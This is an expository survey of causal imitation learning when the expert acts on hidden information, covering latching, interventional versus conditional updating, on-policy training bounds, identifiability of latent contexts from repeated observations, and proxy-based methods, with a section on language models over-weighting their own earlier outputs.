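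Ruan and colleagues applied CAIL-T to MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The state described the patient's condition, such as a prolonged high heart rate, and the action was whether to give a treatment. The reward represented the doctor's aims, such as keeping the patient alive. In simulation, CAIL-T had the highest expected return, while cloning and inverse reinforcement learning failed to match the expert.

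Another calculation that is not in the paper shows that the guarantee is again hard to obtain. With one step it's easy, because copying P(x | s) gives a gap of zero. But suppose the task is longer and the family includes a reward that depends only on the state and varies between states. In the earlier worst-case model, any departure from the expert's choice leads to the state from which the expert would earn least. The imitator can't always guess the expert's choice, so it sometimes ends up in that state instead of where the expert's action would have led. It gains nothing in return, because the reward ignores its action. Every policy therefore has a positive gap.

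Survival is a reward of this kind if the state records whether the patient is alive. A guarantee is possible only if actions affect the reward directly, for example when the expert often ordered an unpleasant treatment and the imitator could avoid that unpleasantness.

For the hospital data, Ruan and colleagues mention a patient's socioeconomic status and the caregivers' experience as possible hidden variables, and neither changes from hour to hour. Private information that lasts through an episode can violate both the Markov property and causal consistency, so bounds that assume new noise at every step may not be valid.

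### Why the history doesn't help

An imitator might hope to infer the private information from earlier steps. With fresh noise it can't, because the current draw is independent of everything before it:

P(uₜ | history, sₜ) = P(uₜ)

Therefore, P(xₜ | history, sₜ) = P(xₜ | sₜ), so a model given the history predicts the expert's next action no better than one given only the current state.

This remains true even if every past draw can be recovered from the log. In the toy store, the manager's order is the exclusive or of the stock level and the hidden factor, so the imitator can compute any past day's factor from that day's stock and order. But yesterday's factor doesn't help predict today's. It affected today's stock, but the imitator already sees the stock.

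Only information from the present step can help. Bareinboim and colleagues consider a system that sees what the manager is about to order and can overrule it. The intended order reveals today's hidden factor, and the best policy is always to do the opposite of what the manager intends. This policy earns 0.9 a day, compared with 0.82 for the best policy based on stock alone and 0.1 for the manager. An imitator that has only the log can't use it, because it requires the manager to stay on and form an intention every day.

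## Private information that lasts through an episode

A patient who is frail at one visit is usually still frail at the next. When private information persists like this, the logged process is no longer Markov in the recorded state, and we can use earlier recorded states and actions to infer the missing information.

Suppose a physician gives frail patients a low dose and everyone else a standard dose, and the records omit frailty. A model given a patient's earlier prescriptions will predict the next one very well, since a patient who gets a low dose at the first visit also gets one at the second. The obvious method is to train such a model on the records and prescribe whatever dose it predicts.

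At the first visit, the model has to guess the dose. If it guesses a low dose, the history at the second visit contains a low dose, which only frail patients received in the log. The model therefore prescribes a low dose again, and it treats each repetition as more evidence of frailty. In this failure, called latching, the imitator repeats its own early action because it treats that action as the expert's. Swamy and colleagues cite reports of latching in the steering, braking and acceleration of self-driving systems, the earliest from 2006.

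### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains the mistake with a problem small enough to solve by hand. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. Let U be the box with the prize, X the box someone opens, and Y = 1 if the opened box contains the prize. The expert knows U and always opens the box with the prize. The log contains X and Y but not U.

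As in the coin game, a prize is certain once the expert has chosen, but not if someone sets the choice from outside:

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/2.

The new effect is on the imitator's beliefs. Suppose the imitator samples its choice from a model fitted to this log and gets box 1. If it then conditions on that choice as if the expert had made it, it concludes that the prize must be in box 1. If it had sampled box 2, it would have been just as certain that the prize was there.

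The false belief matters if the imitator has to act again while the prize stays where it is. After choosing x and seeing y, the two ways of updating are

P(u | x, y) ∝ P(u) × **P(x | u)** × P(y | x, u)

P(u | do(x), y) ∝ P(u) × P(y | x, u)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". They differ only in the factor in bold, the probability that the expert would have chosen x in context u. That factor belongs in the calculation when the expert chose x, and has to go when the imitator did.

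If the imitator opens box 1 and finds the frog, the second formula correctly implies that the prize is in box 2. The first formula gives zero for both boxes, because its bold factor has already ruled out box 2 and the frog rules out box 1.

Over a longer episode, each step contributes its own factors. The correct imitator chooses its next action from

P(xₜ₊₁ | do(x₁),…, do(xₜ), y₁,…, yₜ),

so it learns about the context from the effects of its actions and never from the actions themselves. Ortega and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to Thompson sampling, a well-known method of exploration: draw a context at random according to the current belief, act as the expert would in that context, update on the result and repeat. Under broad conditions the resulting policy converges to the expert's.

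### Twenty rounds with five arms

Ortega and colleagues' second example is a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("arms") that pay out with different probabilities. One of the five arms, chosen at random at the start of the episode, pays out 75 per cent of the time, and the others pay out 25 per cent of the time. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and pulls each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator knows all these probabilities and sees the payouts, but doesn't know which arm is best.

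The arithmetic in the next few paragraphs is not in the paper but follows from its numbers. Before the first pull, each arm has a 20 per cent chance of being the best. The table shows how the imitator's belief that the arm it pulls is the best changes after one round.

| Result of the first pull | Conditioning on the pull | Treating it as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | 82% | 43% |
| No payout | 33% | 8% |

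In the bottom row, conditioning raises the probability the imitator assigns to that arm being the best, even though the pull failed.

We use log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, because pieces of evidence then add up. The log odds here compare the arm just pulled with an arm the imitator has not pulled. Under conditioning, the pull itself adds log(0.6/0.1) = log 6, or about 1.79, in favour of the pulled arm. A payout adds log 3, or about 1.10, and a missing payout subtracts the same amount. A wrong arm pays out only one time in four, so the feedback subtracts 0.55 per pull on average. Each pull of a wrong arm therefore raises its log odds by about 1.24 on average.

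Even a long run of failures doesn't stop the imitator from growing more confident in the arm it pulls, because each failed pull doubles the odds: the pull multiplies them by 6 and the failure divides them by 3. Under intervention, the 1.79 term disappears and only the 0.55 term remains, so the imitator loses confidence in a wrong arm as it keeps pulling it.

Because it copies an unreliable expert, the imitator sometimes pulls other arms too, but this doesn't save it. Suppose it is almost certain of a wrong arm. It pulls that arm 60 per cent of the time, and pulls the best arm 10 per cent of the time, which costs the wrong arm 1.79 + 0.55 = 2.34 on average. In a typical round, the wrong arm's log odds against the best arm still change by

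0.6 × 1.24 − 0.1 × 2.34 = +0.51.

Under intervention the change is about −0.38.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the imitator conditioned on its own pulls, it chose the best arm in 0, 10 and 0 of the last ten rounds of the three runs. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it chose the best arm in 9, 8 and 8.

In one of the failed runs, the imitator pulled arm 3 nineteen times, got five payouts, and never tried arm 1. The correct inference uses only the payouts, and it makes arm 3 about 20,000 times less likely than arm 1 to be the best arm. If the imitator also counts its own nineteen choices of arm 3 as evidence, arm 3 becomes about 31 billion times more likely than arm 1 to be the best.

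The printed runs are more repetitive than the stated probabilities would make likely. An imitator that copies this expert should never pull any arm with probability above 0.6, so the eighteen consecutive pulls of arm 3 at the end of that run should happen at most about once in 10,000 runs. The runs were presumably sampled from a more concentrated distribution than the paper describes. The direction of the result is not in doubt, though. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues ran the same bandit in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) and also found that the conditioning imitator tends to repeat itself while the intervening one approaches the expert.

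### Why a small change can decide the outcome

Clear enough feedback prevents latching because it outweighs the imitator's misreading of its own actions. Swamy and colleagues tested when this happens in their five-lever bandit problem by varying how often the expert pulls a wrong lever and how often the feedback on a pull is false. After 2,000 steps, they checked whether the imitator made more mistakes than the expert, averaging over 100 trials.

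An imitator that treated its own arm pulls as interventions matched the expert at every setting except where the feedback was false half the time and so carried no information. The conditioning imitator matched the expert in some regions and failed in others, with a sharp boundary between them. In one failing case it picked an arm at random and stayed with it, so it was right in a fifth of episodes even after 2,000 steps of evidence.

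The log-odds argument explains the sharp boundary. Let p be the probability that the expert pulls the best arm, q the probability that it pulls any particular other arm, and e the error rate of the feedback. A near-certain belief in a wrong arm grows stronger on average if

(p − q) log(p/q) > (p + q)(1 − 2e) log((1 − e)/e).

The left side is the false evidence from the imitator's own pulls, and the right side is the true evidence from feedback. Near the boundary, a tiny change in either setting reverses the direction in which the belief drifts, which determines the outcome over 2,000 steps. The table gives the tipping points for five arms, again from a calculation that is not in the papers.

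| How often the expert errs | Feedback error rate above which a wrong belief sustains itself |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 3% |
| 40% | about 14% |
| 60% | about 27% |

In the bandit of Ortega and colleagues the expert errs 40 per cent of the time and the feedback misleads 25 per cent of the time, well inside the latching region. (Swamy and colleagues added extra random pulls to their imitators, so the boundaries in their experiment need not fall exactly at these values.)

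The table implies that better experts are riskier to copy in this way. The more consistently the expert acts on the context, the more the imitator treats its own first guess as evidence about that context. Swamy and colleagues observed the same trend, with cloning succeeding over a wider range of feedback as their expert became noisier.

Vuorio and colleagues' general rule compares two sources of evidence about the context, the expert's decisions and the environment's responses. They expect the worst delusions when the expert is deterministic and the environment is noisy, or when the context always affects the expert but only sometimes affects what happens next. Icy roads are an example of the second case. A driver who has heard the forecast slows down everywhere, but the ice may affect the car only when the driver brakes or turns. An imitator without the forecast could conclude from its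 own high speed that there is no ice.

### Training on the imitator's own episodes

Behavioural cloning is an off-policy method, so it trains only on histories the expert produced. An on-policy method also trains on histories the imitator produces, either by asking the expert what to do in them or by comparing whole episodes of the imitator's behaviour with the expert's. Swamy and colleagues prove that on-policy training is much safer when the private information lasts through an episode.

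The results concern asymptotically realizable problems, in which the imitator can't act like the expert at first, but some policy that uses the history gets arbitrarily close to the expert's behavior as the episode goes on. The bandit problem is an example, provided the imitator keeps trying every arm occasionally. The measure of success is the average gap in reward per step between the expert and the imitator.

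Let ε_on(t) be the imitator's error at step t on its own histories, and ε_off(t) its error at step t on the expert's. In a long enough episode, the average gap is at most

H × ε_on(∞) for training on the imitator's own histories with the expert's answers, and

Σₜ [ε_off(t) + δ(t)] for cloning.

H is the largest loss a single mistake can cause if an expert then takes over, ε_on(∞) is the error that remains late in the episode, and δ(t) measures how much uncertainty remains at step t given the history. For methods that compare whole episodes, a bound like the first holds without the factor H. The first bound excludes early errors, while the second includes them in a sum that can be infinite even if the error shrinks to zero.

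Swamy and colleagues show that such a failure can really happen with an imitator on the edge of a cliff. At step t it steps off with probability 1/(t + 1) and gets no reward from then on. Its error tends to zero, but its chance of surviving T steps is

1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1),

so it almost certainly falls and its average reward tends to zero. There is no hidden context on this cliff. The example shows how little a low error on the expert's histories guarantees, whatever the source of the error.

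They also tested two simulated robots, each rewarded for running at a target speed that changes between episodes. The expert saw the target, but the HalfCheetah imitator saw only whether it was running too fast or too slow, and the Ant imitator did not see the target until step 200. Each imitator started from 25 expert episodes of up to 1,000 steps and had two versions, one with only the current state and one with the last five steps of history.

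Giving the cloner history lowered its average reward in both tasks. DAgger, the on-policy method, has the expert label the situations that the imitator reaches, and it showed no such sharp decline. With enough time, DAgger with history predicted the expert's actions better than DAgger without it. After the Ant's target appeared, every method's error fell, and the on-policy errors fell the most.

These experiments used only four training runs per method and a history of five steps, and they don't isolate the cause of the decline. Cloners can misuse history even when nothing is hidden. *MOON* (2026) cites a driving system that was given its own speed and learned that stopped cars tend to stay stopped. In the paper's experiments with navigation systems that follow verbal instructions, past camera images made it harder to recover from a wrong turn. Most of the harm remained when copies of the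 current image, or noise, replaced the past images, so the content of the history can't have been the main problem there. A cloner that gets worse with history may therefore be latching, or it may just handle long inputs badly.

On-policy training corrects the imitator in the situations it gets into, so it works well only if the imitator gets into useful ones. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) trained language models to behave as they would if they had extra information in the prompt. When the model started with more than 60 per cent accuracy, on-policy training did better than off-policy training. At low starting accuracy, off-policy training still worked well, but on-policy training brought only marginal improvement because the model's own attempts rarely included the behaviour to be learned.

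The history also has to reveal the context eventually, and sometimes it doesn't. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, studied a language model that learns mathematics from a copy of itself. The copy is given a written solution and, at each point in the student's attempt, outputs what it would write next. They prove that once the student matches the copy's output averaged over the solutions hidden from the student, the remaining loss equals the conditional mutual information between the copy's next word and the solution, which is how much one reveals about the other beyond the information the student already has.

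The copy outperformed the student mainly on attempts where the student had gone wrong. When Hossain and colleagues cut off failed attempts by a model with 1.7 billion parameters and let the copy and the student each continue them, the copy reached the correct answer 77 per cent of the time and the student 37 per cent. On attempts that had ended correctly, the figures were 99 and 95 per cent. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the gap on failed attempts was smaller, at 67 against 50 per cent. This suggests that much of the gap was due to ability, since the answer to a mathematics problem can be worked out from the question. A larger model would not help to infer a patient's frailty from the age column, because age does not determine frailty.

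### Why more logs of the same kind are not enough

The bandit imitator that treats its pulls as interventions needs to know how the expert behaves in each context. Ortega and colleagues gave it that knowledge, but a log doesn't. Suppose every patient makes two visits, and in the log half the patients get a low dose twice and the other half a standard dose twice. Two very different physicians could have produced this:

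- The first physician sees at both visits whether the patient is frail, and half of them are.
- The second ignores frailty, picks the first dose at random and repeats it for the sake of consistency.

If someone else sets the first dose to low, the first physician prescribes a low dose at the second visit half the time, and the second physician always does. P(X₂ = low | do(X₁ = low)) is therefore 0.5 for the first physician and 1 for the second, although their logs are identical. An imitator that always repeats its own first dose is therefore correct if it is imitating the second physician, but deluded if it is imitating the first.

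Ortega and colleagues reach the same obstacle by asking how to train the imitator. When the expert is available, their solution is "counterfactual teaching". The imitator acts, and the expert, who knows the context, says what they would have done. The training penalises the imitator for giving that answer a low probability, and the episode then continues from the imitator's own action. The imitator learns to treat its past actions as interventions because its actions never depended on the context during training.

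With only a log, this procedure fails the first time the imitator's action differs from the logged one. If the log has a standard dose and the imitator chose a low one, the rest of the logged episode no longer matches the imitator's history. One could switch to another episode that begins with a low dose, but the first physician's episodes of that kind all involve frail patients. The imitator would see a second low dose every time and would learn to latch.

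Ortega and colleagues stress that more data alone would not solve this problem. It persists even in a log that contains every possible sequence, because the context influenced which actions went with which outcomes. Solving it also requires an assumption about the context, and in 2021 they called building one into the training an open problem. Vuorio and colleagues have since proved that infinitely many episodes of infinite length suffice if the context is fixed, the expert responds only to the context and the current state, and each episode visits every state and action again and again.

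### Language models and their own words

A language model learns from text by people who knew things they didn't write down, and then it generates text by predicting one word after another from everything so far, including its own output. Ortega and colleagues argue that this is the bandit problem again. Suppose a user writes the first word, the model the second and the user the third. The user's words are evidence about what the user knows or wants. The model's word is not, so the fourth word should come from

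P(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃),

whereas a model trained to continue text computes P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃). Their illustration is an imagined fast-food assistant that announces cheeseburgers, accepts the correction that the menu has tacos, and announces cheeseburgers again when asked a second time.

They add that since either party might write any word, the model would have to learn each word both as an observation and as an intervention. They also note that if model-written text is included in the next training set, training on it reinforces the model's delusions. They concede that the two predictions will hardly differ when the prompt contains nearly all the relevant information.

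*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a more realistic case. Asked who wrote a certain paper, a model guesses "Maxwell". The name is now in its context, where it looks like a statement by someone who knew the answer, and the model then defends it. A larger model or more of the same text wouldn't help, since the model's predictions about human authors are already right. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes this delusion, and in simple games they confirm that it weakens. Modern assistants are trained heavily on their own output, so the theory doesn't settle whether they still treat their own guesses as evidence.

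Bandit experiments show models getting stuck. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek on a bandit with two equally good arms. The models almost always tried the first arm first and tended to persist after early wins. For Gemini-2.5 at its strictest setting, the share of pulls on the first arm averaged 0.61 with a spread of 0.44, compared with 0.18 for people, which suggests that many runs went almost entirely to one arm.

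But greed could produce the same result. An agent that always pulls the arm that has given the best rewards so far may get stuck without drawing any conclusion from its own choices. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that trained models chose the best arm in an episode either almost always or very rarely. The paper attributes this pattern to greed, though it looks just like latching.

Checking whether repetition alone makes a model more certain of an action can separate the two explanations. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested this with ten arms. Gemma2 2B, a small model, became more certain of an action the more often it appeared in the context, even if the rewards were low. The 27B version became less certain with repetition, though it was still greedy. This evidence suggests that latching in the strict sense is a weakness of small models.

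In other tests, larger models do give undue weight to their own words. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city and then let them answer again, sometimes after advice from a supposed second model. They left the first answer visible in half the cases and hid it in the rest. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. This is a bias because a model's own answer contains nothing that the model couldn't work out again, so seeing it should make no difference. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same bias.

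In an easy task where the experimenters swapped the visible answer for a wrong one, Gemma abandoned it 74.5 per cent of the time, so the models weren't simply copying. The bandit imitator recovers in much the same way when feedback is clear. The bias also vanished when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. A rational reader would give more weight to another model's answer than to its own, because only the other model's answer is independent evidence. But the pattern fits a predictor that has learned how people write, since people usually stand by their own statements and have less reason to stand by someone else's.

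*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in a task where nothing was hidden from the models. The models kept a running total of numbers they looked up in a list in the prompt. The experimenters rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at the hundredth turn. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even for very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which were nearly perfect with an error-free history. One reading is that the unobserved variable is how careful the history's author is. On this reading, the model infers from the mistakes that the author is careless and continues the history with more mistakes.

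Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text, or that no longer seeing their reasoning from earlier turns may have helped. Removing earlier turns from the history reduced the effect in models not trained to reason first.

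But reasoning may just move the problem, because it is also the model's own text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inserted one sentence into the middle of models' reasoning, which falsely claimed to have looked at the grid again and found that the model's second-favourite move was correct. In 201 cases where the model would otherwise have chosen a different move, the sentence switched its preferred action every time if the model had put less than 70 per cent probability on that move, and 62.5 per cent of the time if it had put at least 95 per cent on it. Neutral sentences of similar form did not have this effect. When people write that they have checked something, they usually have, and the models responded as if the same were true of their own text.

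## Recovering the hidden variable from repeated observations and proxies

An imitator can avoid latching by treating its own actions as interventions, but it first needs a model of how the expert behaves in each context. It can learn this model from a log that never records the context if each episode includes several observations that depend on the context but are otherwise independent of each other.

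Suppose half of a physician's patients are frail. At each visit, a frail patient gets a low dose with probability 0.9 and any other patient gets one with probability 0.2, independently of earlier visits. The log contains the doses but not which patients are frail.

### Why three visits are enough and two are not

Let m₁ be the share of patients who get a low dose at the first visit, m₂ the share who get one at both of the first two visits, and m₃ the share who get one at all of the first three:

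m₁ = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.55

m₂ = ½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.2² = 0.425

m₃ = ½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.2³ = 0.3685

To work backwards from these numbers, treat the two rates as unknown and let x² − cx + d = 0 be the quadratic equation that has them as its roots. Both rates then satisfy x² = cx − d and x³ = cx² − dx. Averaging over the patients gives

0.425 = 0.55c − d

0.3685 = 0.425c − 0.55d

so c = 1.1 and d = 0.18. The equation x² − 1.1x + 0.18 = 0 has the roots 0.9 and 0.2. The share w of patients with the higher rate must satisfy 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.55, so w is ½.

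With only two visits per patient, we can't measure m₃, and two numbers aren't enough to determine three unknowns. A model in which 60 per cent of patients have a rate of 0.836 and the other 40 per cent have a rate of 0.121 fits equally well. It predicts m₃ = 0.351, so data from a third visit would rule it out, but adding more patients with two visits each never would.

The calculation relies on a patient's doses being independent given frailty. Only this assumption rules out a physician who picks each patient's first dose at random and then repeats it. Even thirty visits per patient would not distinguish that physician from one who always treats according to frailty.

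### How many views it takes

A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal covers r contexts and three recorded variables that are independent given the context. For each variable, make a table with one row per context, showing how the variable is distributed in that context. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number I for which every choice of I rows is linearly independent. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) show in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* that the tables and the frequencies of the contexts are identifiable, apart from the order of the contexts, if

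I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

Each of the physician's three tables has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), so each has rank 2. The ranks sum to 6, which is just enough for two contexts. If the physician ignored frailty at the third visit, that table would have rank 1, the sum would fall to 5, and the log would be no better than one with two visits.

With three contexts, the ranks of the three tables must sum to at least 8. A table with two possible doses can't have a rank above 2, so three single visits give at most 6. Grouping visits can raise the sum. The first two visits together have four possible outcomes, as do the next two, so each pair's table can have rank 3. A fifth visit adds 2, which brings the sum to 8.

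Four visits are not enough to recover the parameters when there are three contexts and each visit records a two-valued variable. Infinitely many parameter values produce the same log, even though the log has 15 independent frequencies and there are only 14 unknowns. Allman and colleagues take this example from the statistician Leo Goodman.

For r contexts and two-valued variables, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 variables are provably enough "generically", meaning for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Ordinary behaviour can fall into that exceptional set. With four contexts, the formula gives five visits. But if the physician's rate in each context is the same at every visit, there are seven unknowns (four rates and three independent shares). Five visits supply only five independent numbers, which are too few to determine them.

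The theorem also assumes that the number of contexts is known. With real patients, it's rarely obvious whether the physician distinguishes only frail from not frail or uses five grades of frailty.

### What the Markov assumption contributes

In most logs, visits are not independent given frailty, because today's dose affects tomorrow's health and so tomorrow's dose. The Markov assumption still makes it possible to find independent views, and it only has to hold given both the context and the present record.

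Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009) use this in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, where they need six periods if the process is stationary and earlier choices influence later ones. Higgins and Jochmans (2023) explain why in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*. The three views are a patient's records, meaning health and dose together, at visits 2, 4 and 6. Among patients with the same record at visits 1, 3 and 5, these are independent given the context, because each depends only on its neighbours, which are fixed.

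The requirement falls to three periods if the context affects the expert's choices but not how the state changes. The state must then take at least as many values as there are contexts, and changes in the state must shift the expert's choices differently enough across contexts.

Frailty can also change during treatment. In a hidden Markov model, the hidden variable follows a Markov process and each observation depends only on its current value. Given the hidden variable's value at the middle step, the past, present and future observations are independent, so they again provide three views. Allman and colleagues prove that 2r − 1 consecutive two-valued observations are generically enough to identify a model with r hidden states. Fewer are needed when each observation can take more values. For four hidden states, seven two-valued observations or three four-valued ones are enough.

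In that model, the expert's actions can't influence the hidden variable. Hu and Shum (2008) allow this influence in *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables*, and their hidden variable may be continuous. They need five periods of data, or four if the process follows the same rules in every period. They also assume that the hidden variable's previous value affects the current record only through the hidden variable's current value and earlier recorded variables. The recorded variables must also be informative enough to distinguish any two distributions of the hidden variable.

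Their example of a depot manager who decides when to replace bus engines shows that this last condition is demanding. In one version, a hidden factor affects the manager's willingness to keep an engine but does not affect mileage. After a replacement, the next mileage reading is unrelated to the hidden factor, so the condition fails. In a second version, the factor affects how far the bus travels, and the condition should hold. A continuous hidden variable that affects only yes-or-no decisions may therefore be impossible to recover without further assumptions.

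### Why the labels stay arbitrary

Swapping the names of two contexts changes nothing in the log, so one can recover at most an unnamed pair. The ambiguity is more troublesome when one analyzes each state separately. Suppose the analysis finds low-dose rates of 90 and 20 per cent for patients in fair health, and 70 and 40 per cent for patients in poor health. The two separate results don't show whether the 90 per cent group in fair health corresponds to the 70 or the 40 per cent group in poor health.

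Higgins and Jochmans point out that the six-period result leaves this question open, although economists often cite it as if it identified the whole model. Hu and Shum settle the question by assuming monotonicity, for example that one context always has the higher rate. That assumption is reasonable if frail patients are more likely to get a low dose in every state of health, but not if physicians reverse their approach in emergencies.

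Higgins and Jochmans show that the log can usually do the matching itself, because patients who move from fair to poor health link the groups in one state to the groups in the other. They need four periods and three conditions:

- The records before and after a visit must be related in enough different ways to separate the contexts. This is a condition on the rank of a matrix of logged frequencies, so one can test it.
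- For any two contexts, each state must have some route back to itself whose probability differs between the two.
- Some state must have a possible route to or from every other state in all contexts.

Their model lets a physician respond to the previous dose, so its assumptions allow for the consistent physician, but the rank condition fails. If nobody's dose ever changes, all patients with a low dose at the second visit also have one at the first and third, so no variation is left to separate two contexts.

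In a simulation with 500 sequences of four choices each, Higgins and Jochmans estimated the share of a context whose true share was 40 per cent. The estimates averaged 41.4 per cent over 10,000 repetitions, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Behaviour differed greatly between the two contexts, so more similar contexts would require more data.

An imitator that infers the context from its own episode doesn't need a label for the "frail" context. Labels matter if frailty is observed at deployment, because the imitator must then match the observed value to one of the recovered contexts. A few old records that include frailty would be enough to establish this match.

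### From the recovered model to a policy

Once the contexts' frequencies, the expert's behaviour in each and the consequences of each action are known, the imitator can apply the interventional rule that avoids latching. It updates its belief about the context only on the results y of its actions, using P(y | x, u). Leaving out the recorded state to keep the formula short, it then chooses the next action x with probability

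Σᵤ π_E(x | u) P(u | do(x₁),…, do(xₜ), y₁,…, yₜ).

Suppose the log also records whether patients improved, and that a low dose helps 80 per cent of frail patients and 40 per cent of others. The imitator has given a new patient one low dose. The table shows how likely the imitator is to give a second.

| What happened after the first low dose | Treating the dose as an intervention | Treating it as the physician's choice |
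|---|---|---|
| No result available | 55% | 77% |
| The patient improved | 67% | 83% |
| The patient did not improve | 38% | 62% |

In the first row, the method recovers the two contexts from the physician's doses alone, but the imitator's own doses contain no information about a patient. Without other information, the imitator has to keep giving low doses 55 per cent of the time, however long the episode lasts.

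The calculation also requires that the physician have no other private information within each context. If the physician also reacted to how a patient looked that morning, and this affected recovery, P(y | x, u) would confound the effect of the dose with the effect of how the patient looked, even if we knew who was frail.

### An expert that never errs

In a version of the earlier prize-and-frog example, the prize stays in its box for three rounds. In every logged episode, the expert opens box 1 three times or box 2 three times and always finds the prize. Kruskal's condition holds easily, and anyone can sort the episodes into two contexts by eye.

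The expert never opens the wrong box in the log. The log would be the same if both boxes held a prize and the expert merely had a favourite box in each episode. When the expert would have chosen box 1, the probability of a prize in box 2 is 0 if only one box holds a prize and 1 if both do. An imitator that opens box 1 and finds a frog can therefore conclude that the prize is in box 2 only if someone has told it the rules.

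A reliable expert therefore makes the contexts easier to separate but the consequences of mistakes harder to learn. If a physician gives frail patients the wrong dose once in a thousand visits, 10,000 visits by frail patients contain about ten examples of what happens after a wrong dose. That error rate is enough for identification, which assumes an infinite log, but ten cases are a poor basis for deciding whether a treatment is failing.

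Hu and Shum observe that most applied models in economics include random shocks that keep every choice possible, partly because zero probabilities are awkward to compute with. In imitation learning, this amounts to a strong assumption that the expert could make any choice. It would be false for a physician who follows a strict protocol.

### Two noisy measurements of the hidden variable

If patients come only once or twice, other recorded variables can sometimes replace the missing visits. Bo and Ghassami (2026) develop such a method in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*. It requires two proxies of the private information: the previous recorded state, Z, and a noisy measurement, W, such as a delayed laboratory result.

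For example, suppose some patients are all in the same state of health today. Z indicates whether a patient's previous health record was good or poor, and W indicates whether the patient was slow on a walking test. The log shows the following.

| Previous record | Share given a low dose | Share slow on the walking test |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 69% | 62% |
| Good | 34% | 32% |

The method looks for a bridge function, which assigns a score to each test result so that the average score in each row equals the share given a low dose:

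0.62 h(slow) + 0.38 h(fast) = 0.69

0.32 h(slow) + 0.68 h(fast) = 0.34

The solution is h(slow) ≈ 1.133 and h(fast) ≈ −0.033. These scores are not probabilities, but the average score in each hidden group equals the physician's rate for that group. In the model behind the table, 80 per cent of frail patients and 20 per cent of others are slow, so the average is 0.8 × 1.133 − 0.2 × 0.033 = 0.9 among frail patients and 0.2 × 1.133 − 0.8 × 0.033 = 0.2 among others. The bridge function h matches both rates even though nobody knows which patients are frail.

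One can now average the scores over any population whose test results are available. If 38 per cent of all the hospital's patients are slow, the average is 0.38 × 1.133 − 0.62 × 0.033 = 0.41. This is how often the physician would give a low dose if one could put every patient into today's state of health without changing how frail they are:

P(x | do(s)) = Σᵤ π_E(x | s, u) P(u).

This requires three independence conditions. The walking test result must depend only on frailty and noise. Given today's health and frailty, the physician's decision must not depend on the previous record. The two proxies must be unrelated except through frailty. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of being in every state.

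The remaining condition, completeness, requires any function of the hidden variable that averages to zero at every value of Z to be zero everywhere. When the variables take finitely many values, this means that a matrix must be invertible. In the example, the matrix contains the percentages from the walking test, and it is invertible because 62 and 32 differ. If they were 62 and 61, the method would divide by 0.01 instead of 0.30, and a small sampling error would cause large errors in the scores.

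### When the proxy policy is the better one

The intervention in this formula sets the state rather than the action, so the resulting policy does not necessarily have the best consequences. Bo and Ghassami's imitator takes the most probable action under P(x | do(s)), which in the example is the standard dose, at 59 per cent. Suppose half the logged patients in this state had a poor previous record. The physician then gave a low dose to 51.5 per cent of all logged patients in this state, because they are frailer than average. In this hospital, an imitator that sees only today's state would therefore agree with the physician more often if it gave a low dose.

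The interventional policy does better if deployment breaks the link between health and frailty but the share of frail patients stays the same. The standard dose would then match the physician's choice 59 per cent of the time, and the low dose 41 per cent.

Bo and Ghassami compared the proxy method with two kinds of cloning. The first used only the current state, and the second also used the previous state and the noisy measurement. In a simulation with 100 to 1,000 training examples, the first got worse when the state's relation to the hidden variable shifted, and the second got worse when the measurement process changed. The proxy method stayed about as accurate in both cases.

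Bo and Ghassami also used hourly intensive-care records from several hospitals. The state was five vital signs, and the private information was the previous lactate level, a blood measurement that reflects how ill a patient is. The proxy method had a lower error than both kinds of cloning after the patient mix and the measurement process changed. The records contain no treatment decisions, so Bo and Ghassami simulated the expert with a rule based on the vital signs and lactate, then measured agreement with that rule rather than patient outcomes. This is weaker evidence for the method than real prescriptions would provide. The test patients also had higher lactate levels, and the theory does not guarantee in general that the method works when the frequency of each hidden condition changes.

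### Using the history as a proxy

When the private information persists across steps, successive states can serve as the two proxies. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use the previous and current states to correct estimates of a new policy's expected reward from a log that includes rewards. Their method multiplies matrices of logged frequencies along each trajectory, and each step requires a matrix inverse. If the private information is redrawn at every step, the inverse doesn't exist and the method fails, as does any other use of the history.

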